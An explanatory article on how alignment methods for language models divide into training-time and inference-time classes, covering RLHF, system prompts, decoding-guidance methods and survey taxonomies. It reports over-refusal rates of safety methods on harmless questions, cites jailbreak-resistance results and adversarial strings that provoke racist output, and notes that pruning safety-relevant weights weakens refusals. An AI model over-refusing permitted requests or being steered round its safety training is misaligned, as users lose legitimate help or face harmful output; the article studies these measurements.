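# Training-time and inference-time alignment: how the division sorts alignment methods, and where it fails

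## How a language model is trained and run

Training-time alignment and inference-time alignment are two classes of methods for controlling what an AI language model writes. Training-time alignment changes a model's weights before the model answers users. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model computes. Inference means running a finished model, and inference-time alignment shapes the outputs while the model answers a request, leaving the weights fixed. Researchers also call this test-time or decoding-time alignment.

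In older research on language processing, "alignment" meant matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) note in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. They define it as guiding models to behave in accord with human values and goals. For sorting methods, it is enough to define alignment as getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend, or as a stated set of principles requires. These aims can conflict. For example, a model that never discusses drug doses may suit its developer but be useless to a nurse.

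### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.9, and all the other tokens would share the remaining 0.1. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

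P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Decoding turns these probabilities into text, one token at a time. In greedy decoding, the simplest method, the software picks the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. In sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers, and the model has a probability distribution over them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

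A language model uses its weights to compute an output from its input. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, arranged in 126 layers. Each layer computes a list of 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The weights stay the same for every request, but the activations depend on the input, and even a slight change in wording changes them. An instruction placed before a question can therefore change the answer without changing the weights.

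### The stages of training

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in its training data. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the data are a huge, varied collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions poorly. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the two kinds of model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

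Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and timings for its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The stages for the model with 32 billion weights ran as follows.

| Stage | Training material | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, academic papers and other general sources | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44.5 days |
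| Midtraining | Selected code, mathematics and question-answering data | two runs of 100 billion tokens | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, so that the model can handle long inputs | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Post-training | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, tasks for reinforcement learning | far less than in pretraining | about 9 days |

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and would have cost $2.75 million at ordinary rental prices. Post-training took roughly a sixth of that time, including repeat runs of each step with different settings. Its share of the computation can be even smaller. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 5% of its computing for the reasoning model R1 on post-training. But that share is rising. The next version of the Olmo model, 3.1 Think, went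 through four weeks of reinforcement learning on 200 chips, and Lambert expects developers to keep devoting more computing to this stage.

Midtraining is the newest of these stages and the least settled. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that midtraining still lacks a standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised material with general text, usually with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Developers use it mainly to strengthen particular abilities. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long inputs.

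Post-training has no sharp boundary with the stages before and after it. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 already contained instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and Lambert counts some midtraining as post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "post-training" much more broadly. Its "post-training" techniques include refining a model for specific tasks, which changes the weights, and letting a model use more computing power when it generates outputs, which need not change them. Whether a method changes the weights is therefore a safer guide to its class than the name of the stage.

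After post-training, the developer fixes the weights and deploys the model by running copies on servers or publishing the weights for others to run. Answering requests does not normally change the weights. To improve the model by further training, the developer trains a new version and replaces the old one.

### The basic methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of post-training. Developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want and continue training the model on these pairs. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the loss is computed only on the response tokens. Xiao and Zhu say that a typical dataset has tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer if the quality is high.

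Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model for qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. A second model, the reward model, learns from human preferences to score responses as people would judge them, and the language model is trained to earn high scores. In the textbook's example, a language model gives four answers to a question about living in a more environmentally friendly way. Annotators ranked the advice to switch to an electric car or a bicycle first and the advice to go off-grid last, and the reward model learns to give scores that reproduce their ranking. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the Olmo team used, trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

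Those methods change the weights of the model that answers users, but a system prompt leaves them unchanged. It is text that a company places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight, to supply information such as the date or to correct a habit of the model. Lambert's example is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate. The software joins the system prompt and the user's message into a single sequence of tokens, which the model continues like any other. It does so reliably because post-training used thousands of conversations in the same format, so even this inference-time method depends on earlier training.

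Best-of-n also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The software samples n responses to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A related method, rejection sampling, also samples and scores many responses, but then fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Best-of-n is therefore an inference-time method and rejection sampling a training-time method, although they share most of their steps. "Inference-time" means that the weights of the answering model stay fixed, even if the method needs another trained model, as best-of-n needs a reward model.

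Xiao and Zhu sort alignment methods in nearly this way, into fine-tuning on labelled data, fine-tuning with a reward model, and alignment during inference by prompting or rescoring outputs. They add that developers typically use all three on the same model, one after another.

### One problem and two places to act

Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop giving overconfident medical advice. It may well have to ask for caution, because models have become less likely to offer it by default. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that, across successive generations of language models, the share of outputs with a medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is no substitute for a doctor, fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Omitting a disclaimer removes one signal that the user should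 check the answer, though it is different from overconfidence, since an answer can carry a disclaimer and still be confidently wrong.

The company can retrain the model. It might pay doctors to write careful answers and fine-tune the model on those, or have them compare pairs of answers and use the comparisons for RLHF. Either method produces new weights, and every copy of the new model includes the change.

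The developer can also adjust the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's weights. It can add a line to the system prompt instructing the assistant to state what it does not know and when to see a doctor. It can also generate several drafts and choose among them with a reward model that penalises unwarranted certainty. If one draft in five is suitably cautious, a batch of eight independent drafts will contain at least one about 83% of the time, though the reward model must still identify it. Generating eight drafts takes roughly eight times as much computation as generating one.

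A short warning in the prompt may achieve very little. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each question had four versions, ranging from one with no warning to one whose warning ended with "If uncertain, answer cautiously." The models' accuracy hardly changed, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%. This is not a failing in itself, because the warnings didn't change the questions or the right answers. The problem was the models' reported confidence. Only GPT-5 was comparatively well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. When a second test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence.

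All five models received the same warnings, so GPT-5's better calibration must come from the model rather than the prompt. This is limited evidence in favour of retraining, because the experiment used brief, generic warnings on examination questions and all five models are now old. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also did not compare a carefully written system prompt with a model fine-tuned for the same purpose, the choice the company faces.

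Whichever route the company takes, it will want to know how far the assistant's behaviour has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x. In words: take the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome has become, and average these values, weighting each outcome by its new probability.

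Say that the original assistant answers a certain medical question overconfidently with probability 0.8 and cautiously with probability 0.2, and that after the change each kind of answer has probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22

An assistant that had not changed would score 0, and one that had become cautious every time would score ln(1 / 0.2), or about 1.61. Swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.19 instead of 0.22, so the order matters and the measure is not a distance in the everyday sense. It also doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. In RLHF, developers commonly use it to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Lambert points out that researchers can calculate it for best-of-n too, so they can compare methods from both classes on one scale.

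If fine-tuning and a new system prompt both bring the assistant to even odds on this question, both have a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original, but they may behave differently on the next question. If someone deletes the system prompt, the assistant returns to its old odds at the next request. The fine-tuned model's caution doesn't depend on the prompt, though further training could wear it away. A user might argue either version out of its caution, and the KL divergence doesn't show which would give in first. If we know when a method acts, how much do we know about how long its effect lasts, how well it holds under pressure, what it costs and who can apply or remove it?

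## Origins in research on controllable text generation

Alignment research took the division between training and inference from controllable text generation, a branch of language processing that aims to give a model's text a chosen attribute, such as a topic, a cheerful tone or freedom from insults. An ordinary language model represents P(x), the probability of a text x. Controlled generation requires P(x | a), the probability of x given that it has the attribute a. Researchers can train a model to represent P(x | a) directly, or they can keep an existing model and correct its probabilities as it generates text.

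*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in chatbots. In conditional training, the model learns from examples labelled with the attribute to be controlled. Weighted decoding raises or lowers the scores of candidate words during generation. The study used both methods to control attributes such as how often a bot repeated itself or asked questions.

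### Control codes and a frozen model

Later that year, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied conditional training on a much larger scale, with a model of 1.63 billion weights that learned from 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a control code for its source or genre, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The codes came from where the text was found, so nobody had to label it by hand. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code Horror and a customer review of a kitchen tool, with a rating of 4.0, after the code Reviews. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. It also fixed the list of codes, so adding one would have required more training.

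CTRL counts as a training-time method. The model learns what each control code means during training, but the user chooses the code for each request at inference.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) paired a tiny attribute model with the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, whose weights were left frozen. The attribute model for topics was a list of relevant words, which needed no training, and the one for sentiment was a classifier with roughly a thousand trained parameters per attribute.

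To produce each token, the software first estimates how strongly the text shows the attribute. It then calculates small changes to GPT-2's stored activations that would raise that estimate and applies them, usually repeating this step three to ten times. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the altered activations, and the software samples a token from those. On its own, this procedure soon produces nonsense, so Dathathri and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence from the unmodified model and blended the new probabilities with the old ones. Setting the control strength to zero restores the original GPT-2.

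Human raters judged 11.1% of the unguided texts to be on the requested topic. Best-of-n raised this only to 15.8%, because GPT-2 rarely wrote on the topic without guidance. Changing the activations as well raised it to 51.7%. The guidance used a few thousand trained parameters or none, yet guided GPT-2 roughly matched CTRL, which had taken two weeks to train. In direct comparisons, guided GPT-2 did a little better on topic (56.0% against 50.0%) and a little worse on sentiment (70.0% against 76.7%).

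The same method could make GPT-2 produce less toxic (hateful or abusive) text. When the input contained a string of words optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two groups and rose from 8% to 10% for a third. Dathathri and colleagues also noted that someone could use such a method to produce toxic text on purpose.

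### Correcting the next token

Altering activations for every token was slow. The methods that followed mostly left them alone and corrected the output probabilities, using Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, give it in this form:

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far and next token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The language model supplies the first factor on the right, and a classifier supplies the second.

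Suppose that the medical assistant from the previous section has written "This treatment", and that the model gives "will" a probability of 0.6 and "may" a probability of 0.4. The classifier estimates that the finished answer will be suitably cautious with probability 0.1 after "will" and 0.9 after "may". Multiplying gives

- "will": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- "may": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

These add up to 0.42, so the software divides both by 0.42 to turn them back into probabilities. "Will" falls to about 0.14 and "may" rises to about 0.86. The KL divergence of the new pair from the original is about 0.45. If the classifier is right, 0.42 is also the chance that the unguided model would have given a cautious answer from this point.

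If the classifier were exact and this correction were applied at every token, the assistant's answers would follow the same distribution as the unguided model's cautious answers. Sampling from the unguided model and discarding every incautious answer would have the same effect, but Yang and Klein point out that this can be very inefficient. The correction can't introduce anything new, because a token with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the classifier's score.

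The classifier has to predict how the text will end. For example, the word "will" often leads to an overconfident sentence, though the word itself is not overconfident. Yang and Klein therefore cut each training text off at every possible point and gave each fragment the complete text's label. They tested the method on poetry. Given a line from one of Shakespeare's sonnets, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and GPT-2 with the classifiers succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, which suggests that the check is an imperfect measure of success.

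A classifier of this type has to examine each candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) had avoided this by using a small language model trained, like CTRL, on labelled text. It runs this model twice, once with the label for the wanted attribute and once with the opposite label, and compares the two sets of probabilities to obtain a classifier score for every token in the vocabulary at once. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.116 for the method of Dathathri and colleagues. *GeDi* also raises the classifier's score to a power greater than 1 to strengthen its influence. With a power of 2, "may" in the example above would rise to 0.98.

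Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small fine-tuned models, an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

new probability ∝ P(token) × ( P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token) )^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the control. In the main test, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%. Further pretraining of the base model on non-toxic text lowered it only to 36%. An expert and anti-expert fine-tuned for about three minutes on small samples, with some 650 toxic comments, still reduced toxicity substantially. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could neither see nor change, because OpenAI's paid interface returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens.

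Some requirements apply only to a complete text, for example that it contain every word on a list. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduced NADO, a method that uses such yes-or-no tests to guide the choice of each token. A helper model estimates the chance that the base model's text will pass the test, both before and after each candidate token is added. NADO multiplies the token's probability by the second estimate divided by the first. If the medical assistant had to pass a test for caution, the new probability of "may" would be 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.42, again about 0.86. Meng and colleagues trained the helper on the base model's own samples, so its training data resembled the texts it would guide. If the helper's estimates are exact, the guided model always passes the test and stays as close to the base model in KL divergence as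 that requirement allows.

Low cost was a large part of these methods' appeal. Liu, Sap and colleagues observed that fine-tuning the largest models was becoming too expensive for most researchers, who could still afford a small helper model.

### How the surveys sorted the methods

By 2020 researchers were dividing the field into two parts. Krause and colleagues distinguished training a model for control from guiding it with a classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a large set of prompts for measuring toxic output, applied a similar division to a safety problem. It separated "data-based" detoxification, which continues pretraining on chosen text, from "decoding-based" detoxification, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

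Surveys took longer to classify methods by timing. *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2020) sorted methods by the part of the generation process they affect. One of its five modules was the training objective, and others covered the input and the model's internal operations. Zhang, Song and colleagues divided methods into three classes and assessed each one in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), which first appeared in 2022.

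| Class | Computing cost | Text quality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | standard training, efficient generation | higher | weaker |
| Retraining or redesign | expensive training | higher | better |
| Post-processing (the model stays fixed and a separate module guides decoding) | efficient training, inefficient generation | lower | better |

These verdicts describe the methods of their day and were disputable even then. Meng and colleagues cited the three classes and presented NADO as a post-processing method that kept text quality high and took at most twice as long as the base model.

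*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by the stage at which they intervene. The training stage includes retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The inference stage includes prompting, changes to activations, and interventions in decoding, including all the methods in the worked example above.

Zhang and colleagues classified prompt methods under fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues thought that this called for clearer distinctions, and moved them to inference. The two groups had mainly different kinds of prompt in mind. A written instruction such as "reply politely" involves no training. A soft prompt is a list of numbers fed to the model in place of words, and researchers find those numbers by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a model's weights. Most of the prompt methods that Zhang and colleagues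 discussed were trained in this way, so it was reasonable to classify them as fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues explained that they grouped soft prompts with written ones because the model's own weights usually stay fixed.

Neither survey is fully consistent. Zhang and colleagues defined fine-tuning as adjusting some or all of the model's parameters, but included methods that adjust none of them. Liang and colleagues put most soft prompts under inference but listed DisCup, which also trains a prompt for a frozen model, under fine-tuning. The disagreement is over whether a method counts as training only if it changes the model's own weights, or also if it trains something else, such as a prompt. A soft prompt is an inference-time method under the first definition but belongs with fine-tuning under the second, while a written instruction is an inference-time method under both.

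### From one attribute to general conduct

RLHF itself began partly as a way of controlling a single attribute. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues compared their plug-and-play method with a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write text that people would judge positive. Human raters found the right sentiment in 13.3% of the fine-tuned model's texts, against 84.4% for the plug-and-play method. An automatic classifier put the fine-tuned model at 77.8%, so classifier scores evidently could not replace human ratings.

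InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, had the far broader aim of following people's instructions as they intended, whatever the subject. Zhang and colleagues described this as aligning a model with its users but still listed it as a form of controllable generation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) treats detoxification as an aim of alignment and keeps the old division of methods into training and decoding, with RLHF's usual algorithm and DPO on the training side. Its own decoding method uses the same Bayes' rule formula as FUDGE. Alignment research also kept the KL penalty that the plug-and-play method had used.

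General conduct is harder to specify than a topic or a tone. For example, a user might ask how to lose weight quickly. A flat refusal avoids harmful advice but may lead the user to a worse source, so Liang and colleagues prefer an answer that warns of the dangers and recommends a nutritionist or doctor. A toxicity classifier would flag neither reply. Developers therefore needed a measure of overall quality, and the reward model became the usual one. It returns a score rather than the probability of an attribute, so reward-guided decoding has to use a modified version of the formula.

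The broader training also made simple prompts more effective. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared prompting with FUDGE, DExperts and two other decoding methods on newer models. On most tasks, prompting an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow instructions, worked better than the specialised methods. With Mistral Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, people rated the prompted answers 7.86 out of 10 for avoiding toxicity and the FUDGE-guided answers 7.35, a gap not much larger than the stated margin of error. Prompting was weaker on structural demands such as an exact number of words.

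The percentages from 2019 to 2021 therefore reflect what worked on GPT-2 and its contemporaries, which continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions. They are a poor guide to choosing a method now. The success of prompting also cannot be credited to inference-time methods alone, because developers had already trained the models to follow prompts.

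## How surveys draw the line, and four criteria behind it

Surveys of alignment took the division by timing from research on controllable generation, along with the disputes about borderline methods. They agree that RLHF belongs to training and a system prompt to inference, but disagree about how to classify methods that train something other than the answering model, or that change its weights after training has ended.

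### The main classifications

*On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) sorts alignment methods into reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and inference-time alignment. The inference-time class covers prompting and "post-processing", in which the model or added software checks a draft answer and repairs it. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both happen in training and differ in how the model learns, so only part of the scheme concerns time. The classes also differ in the computing resources they need. RLHF has to keep at least three large models in memory (the model in training, a frozen copy of its starting point and the reward model). Fine-tuning needs one or two, and prompting involves no training.

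Xiao and Zhu use nearly the same three groups but divide the two training groups differently. They discuss DPO alongside RLHF as an improved way to learn from human preferences, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it trains the model directly on responses. Under both classifications, DPO changes the weights before deployment. On the inference side, Xiao and Zhu describe best-of-n as a form of reranking, which machine translation researchers have long used. When a complex model took too many resources to train as a generator, these researchers could use it just to choose among finished outputs.

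In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) cover only inference-time methods, which they call "training-free", and group them by stage of generation. Before decoding, a method can rewrite the prompt or screen it for attacks. During decoding, it can alter activations or token probabilities, or search among partial answers. After decoding, it can filter or correct the finished text. One example is URIAL, which places a system prompt and three sample exchanges before the user's question. Pan, Li and colleagues report that a base model prompted this way can perform about as well as a fine-tuned one. They concede that a model may need fine-tuning before such methods work, so "training-free" describes only the added step.

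*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers ways to fit a model to individual users, such as a beginner and an expert who may want different answers to the same question. It includes a decision tree for choosing a method, which Xie and colleagues describe as over-simplified. In the tree, a developer with no feedback about what users prefer relies on user modelling, for example by building a chatbot that remembers personal facts because people generally like to be remembered. A developer with feedback uses training-time methods if they can fine-tune the model and inference-time methods if they can't. User modelling could happen at either stage, since remembered facts might go into a prompt and simulated users might supply training data.

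The preprint *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) groups inference-time methods by where they act. External controls, such as prompts, filters and changes to token probabilities, act outside the model. Internal manipulations change its activations, suppress unwanted knowledge or remove parts of the network. System-level orchestration has several models debate or check one another's work. The preprint also argues that training-time and inference-time methods differ in where control acts, how persistent it is and what guarantees it can offer. These properties are separate, so a method can resemble training-time methods in some of them and inference-time methods in others.

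### Aligner, a trained model that works at inference

Aligner is a model that corrects another model's answers. After the original model answers the user's question, Aligner rewrites the answer, copying what is acceptable and changing the rest. It is trained to learn the difference between initial answers and better ones. If the medical assistant from earlier sections wrote "This treatment will cure you", a corrector of this kind might keep the description of the treatment, change "will" to "may" and add advice to see a doctor. The assistant's weights stay the same, and the corrector does not need access to them.

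Wang and colleagues classify Aligner as inference-time alignment, which they say "evades the need for training and labeled data". That description fits a written instruction, but Aligner has to be trained. Pan and colleagues list it among training-free methods but write that it "trains a separate model". Xie and colleagues also place it at inference, with methods that mostly adjust token probabilities, although Aligner edits finished text.

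*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2025), by contrast, distinguishes training-time methods, tuning-free methods and "assisted inference", in which a developer trains a weaker model to guide a stronger one. Assisted inference includes Aligner and sampling guided by a small reward model, as in best-of-n. The paper calls such methods "essentially the same as training-time methods". It focuses on users whose preferences vary and change. A corrector trained to make answers thorough is of little use to someone who now wants short ones, and training another corrector takes new data.

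Their own method, also called Amulet, trains nothing. The user states a preference in words, and the software computes the next-token probabilities both with and without that statement. It then exaggerates the difference over several rounds, while a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the result close to the prompted model. Suppose that "may" has a probability of 0.4 normally and 0.6 when the user has asked for caution, and that "will" has 0.6 and 0.4. The first round multiplies each prompted probability by a power of its ratio to the unprompted one. With a power of 1, the results are

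- "may": 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.9
- "will": 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.27

After rescaling, "may" has a probability of about 0.77. To change the preference, the user only has to change the words.

The objection of Zhang, Bai and colleagues holds only for a corrector with one fixed aim. Xie and colleagues describe MetaAligner, an extension of Aligner whose prompt can change its objectives. A trained helper can therefore adapt to a new preference without new training, much as an instruction-tuned assistant does. Somebody still had to collect data and train the helper first, but that doesn't settle whether the original model has changed.

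A comparison with a method called Second Thoughts supports the same point. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the developer takes pairs of unaligned and aligned responses and trains the answering model to make the edits that turn one into the other, so that it can recover from a harmful context. Aligner learns a very similar skill. Wang and colleagues classify Second Thoughts as fine-tuning and Aligner as inference, and the main difference is which model learned to make the corrections. This matters to anyone who can download the answering model, because a copy includes the skill if the model was trained with Second Thoughts but not if it relied on Aligner.

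### Chain of Hindsight, a trained model that needs a label

Chain of Hindsight trains the answering model itself, yet its effect depends on text supplied at inference. The developer starts with pairs of better and worse responses, and attaches the label "Good" to the better one and "Bad" to the worse one. By training on both, the model learns

P(y | x, r)

the probability of a response y to a prompt x, given the label r. When the model answers users, the software supplies the label "Good". The design resembles that of CTRL, the 2019 model with control codes, except that the code now stands for quality instead of genre.

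Wang and colleagues class Chain of Hindsight as supervised fine-tuning. This is reasonable because the weights change, but the model also needs the right label at inference time to behave well. For the medical assistant, cautious answers would be labelled "Good" and overconfident ones "Bad" in training, and the model would learn to write both. In its reliance on the label, the method is as fragile as a system prompt. If the software left the label out, the training would not determine which kind of answer the user got, and someone who could insert "Bad" might get overconfident answers.

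Xie and colleagues describe a wider family of such "steerable" models and classify all of them under training. Some developers train a model to adapt to values the user writes in the system prompt, and others train it to respond to a description of the user. In each case, training gives the model the ability to behave in several ways, and text supplied with the request selects one.

The same survey classifies steering vectors and soft prompts learned for each user by how they are made, and places them under training because the developer has to learn a separate set of numbers for each person. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classifies steering vectors by how they are used, and places them under inference because the software adds them to the activations as the model runs.

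### When the label changes the result

Such disagreements can affect what researchers conclude from experiments. Pan and colleagues compared one fine-tuning method with three training-free methods on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained for safety. They measured how often each system resisted plainly harmful questions, resisted adversarial attacks (prompts written to get around its safety training), and refused harmless questions.

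| Method | Class in the survey | Harmful questions resisted | Attacks resisted | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | none | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding | fine-tuning | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | before decoding | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | during decoding | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | after decoding | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

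The unmodified Llama 2 already resisted nearly all of the plainly harmful questions, so results on them barely differ between methods. SCANS, which steers the model's activations, resisted almost every attack and refused fewer harmless questions than the unmodified model. SafeDecoding also resisted most attacks but refused more than half of the harmless questions. Pan and colleagues conclude that training-free methods can match or surpass fine-tuning.

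However, the only method on the fine-tuning side is SafeDecoding, which *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists as a decoding strategy. SafeDecoding compares the token probabilities of a safety-trained "expert" model with those of the base model, much as DExperts did, and uses the difference to steer generation. The expert has to be trained, but the correction happens while the model answers. On that reading, the experiment compares four inference-time methods and does not test ordinary fine-tuning. It also uses a single method for each stage and one model from 2023, so it is good evidence for SCANS on that model but weak evidence about training-time and inference-time methods as classes.

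The experiment also applied each method to systems that had already had the same safety training, so it can't show how well inference-time methods would work as a replacement for training.

### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning aims to stop a model from using particular knowledge, such as someone's personal data or instructions for building a bomb. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network, originally to make a model smaller and faster. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classifies both as inference-time methods. This looks odd because both can alter a model permanently, but the explanation is different for each.

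The preprint covers only unlearning methods that work by intervening as the model generates text, "not by rewriting model parameters". GUARD, for example, detects when a request touches on restricted knowledge and penalises continuations that would express it. In-Context Unlearning changes the labels, within the prompt, on examples that the model should disregard. These are plainly inference-time methods, but they often suppress the knowledge without erasing it, so a determined attacker may still recover it.

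Other methods with the same aim do change the weights. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of model editing that can remove harmful behaviour. The developer locates the parameters that hold the unwanted or outdated knowledge, then changes only those and leaves the rest frozen. Pan and colleagues list δ-Unlearning, a mixed form that learns a correction to token probabilities by comparing smaller models and applies it to a larger model, which stays unchanged. The term "unlearning" therefore describes a method's goal but not when or where the method acts.

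Pruning is harder to defend as an inference-time method because a weight that a developer has removed is missing from every later answer, whether or not anyone applies a further control. The preprint itself describes pruning to reduce bias as adjacent to inference-time methods rather than a clear example of them, and notes that most pruning for privacy takes place before deployment. One exception it gives is SafePTR, which removes harmful tokens from the computation for a particular request and leaves the weights unchanged.

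Pruning can also permanently damage a model's safety. The preprint cites an experiment in which removing about 3% of the parameters, chosen from regions that matter for safety, made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Compression could accidentally have the same effect while barely changing the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

The preprint seems to file pruning under inference because it includes every intervention still available after training ends. Weeks may pass before a finished model answers its first user, and developers can prune it or merge it with other models in that interval. Wu and colleagues call their method "tuning-free", although it adds a "safety vector" to the weights of a fine-tuned model. A division into training and inference has no obvious place for work done after training but before the model answers requests.

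### Four criteria

The disputed cases become easier to describe if we replace the question of timing with four narrower ones.

One criterion is whether the weights of the answering model change, which separates best-of-n from rejection sampling. The answering model is the one that writes the original response, so this criterion classes Aligner as an inference-time method and Chain of Hindsight as a training-time method.

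A separate criterion is whether most of the computation happens before or after the request. Developers train the model once and can spread that computation over its lifetime, while the user waits for any computation done at inference. For methods that use both, the answer depends on how many requests the system receives. Suppose training a reward model takes as much computation as generating a million answers, and the company then uses best-of-8, which generates seven extra answers per request. Ignoring the computation needed to score the answers, the extra sampling exceeds the training after about 143,000 requests. A busy service might reach that number in a day, while a small clinic using the same method might never reach it.

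A third property is persistence, which we can test by copying the answering model's weights to another computer and running the model there without a system prompt or any added software. A model trained with RLHF behaves much as before, while one that relied on best-of-n or Aligner goes back to its uncorrected answers. With Chain of Hindsight, the training remains in the weights, but the desired behaviour depends on a label that is no longer there. The test doesn't show whether the behaviour would survive further training or a skilful attack.

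Finally, methods differ in whether they act on the training data, the weights, the activations, the token probabilities, the context or the surrounding software. This largely determines who can apply them. Anyone can write a prompt, but only someone who runs the model can change its activations.

| Method | Do the answering model's weights change? | When does the main computation happen? | Does the effect persist if nothing further is applied? | Where does the method act? |
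|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | before the request | yes | weights |
| System prompt | no | after the request, in small amounts | no | context |
| Best-of-n with a trained reward model | no | both; the balance depends on use | no | surrounding software |
| Aligner | no | both; the balance depends on use | no | surrounding software |
| Chain of Hindsight | yes | before the request | only if the software supplies "Good" | weights and context |
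| Unlearning by editing weights | yes | before the request | yes | weights |
| Unlearning during generation | no | after the request | no | token probabilities or context |

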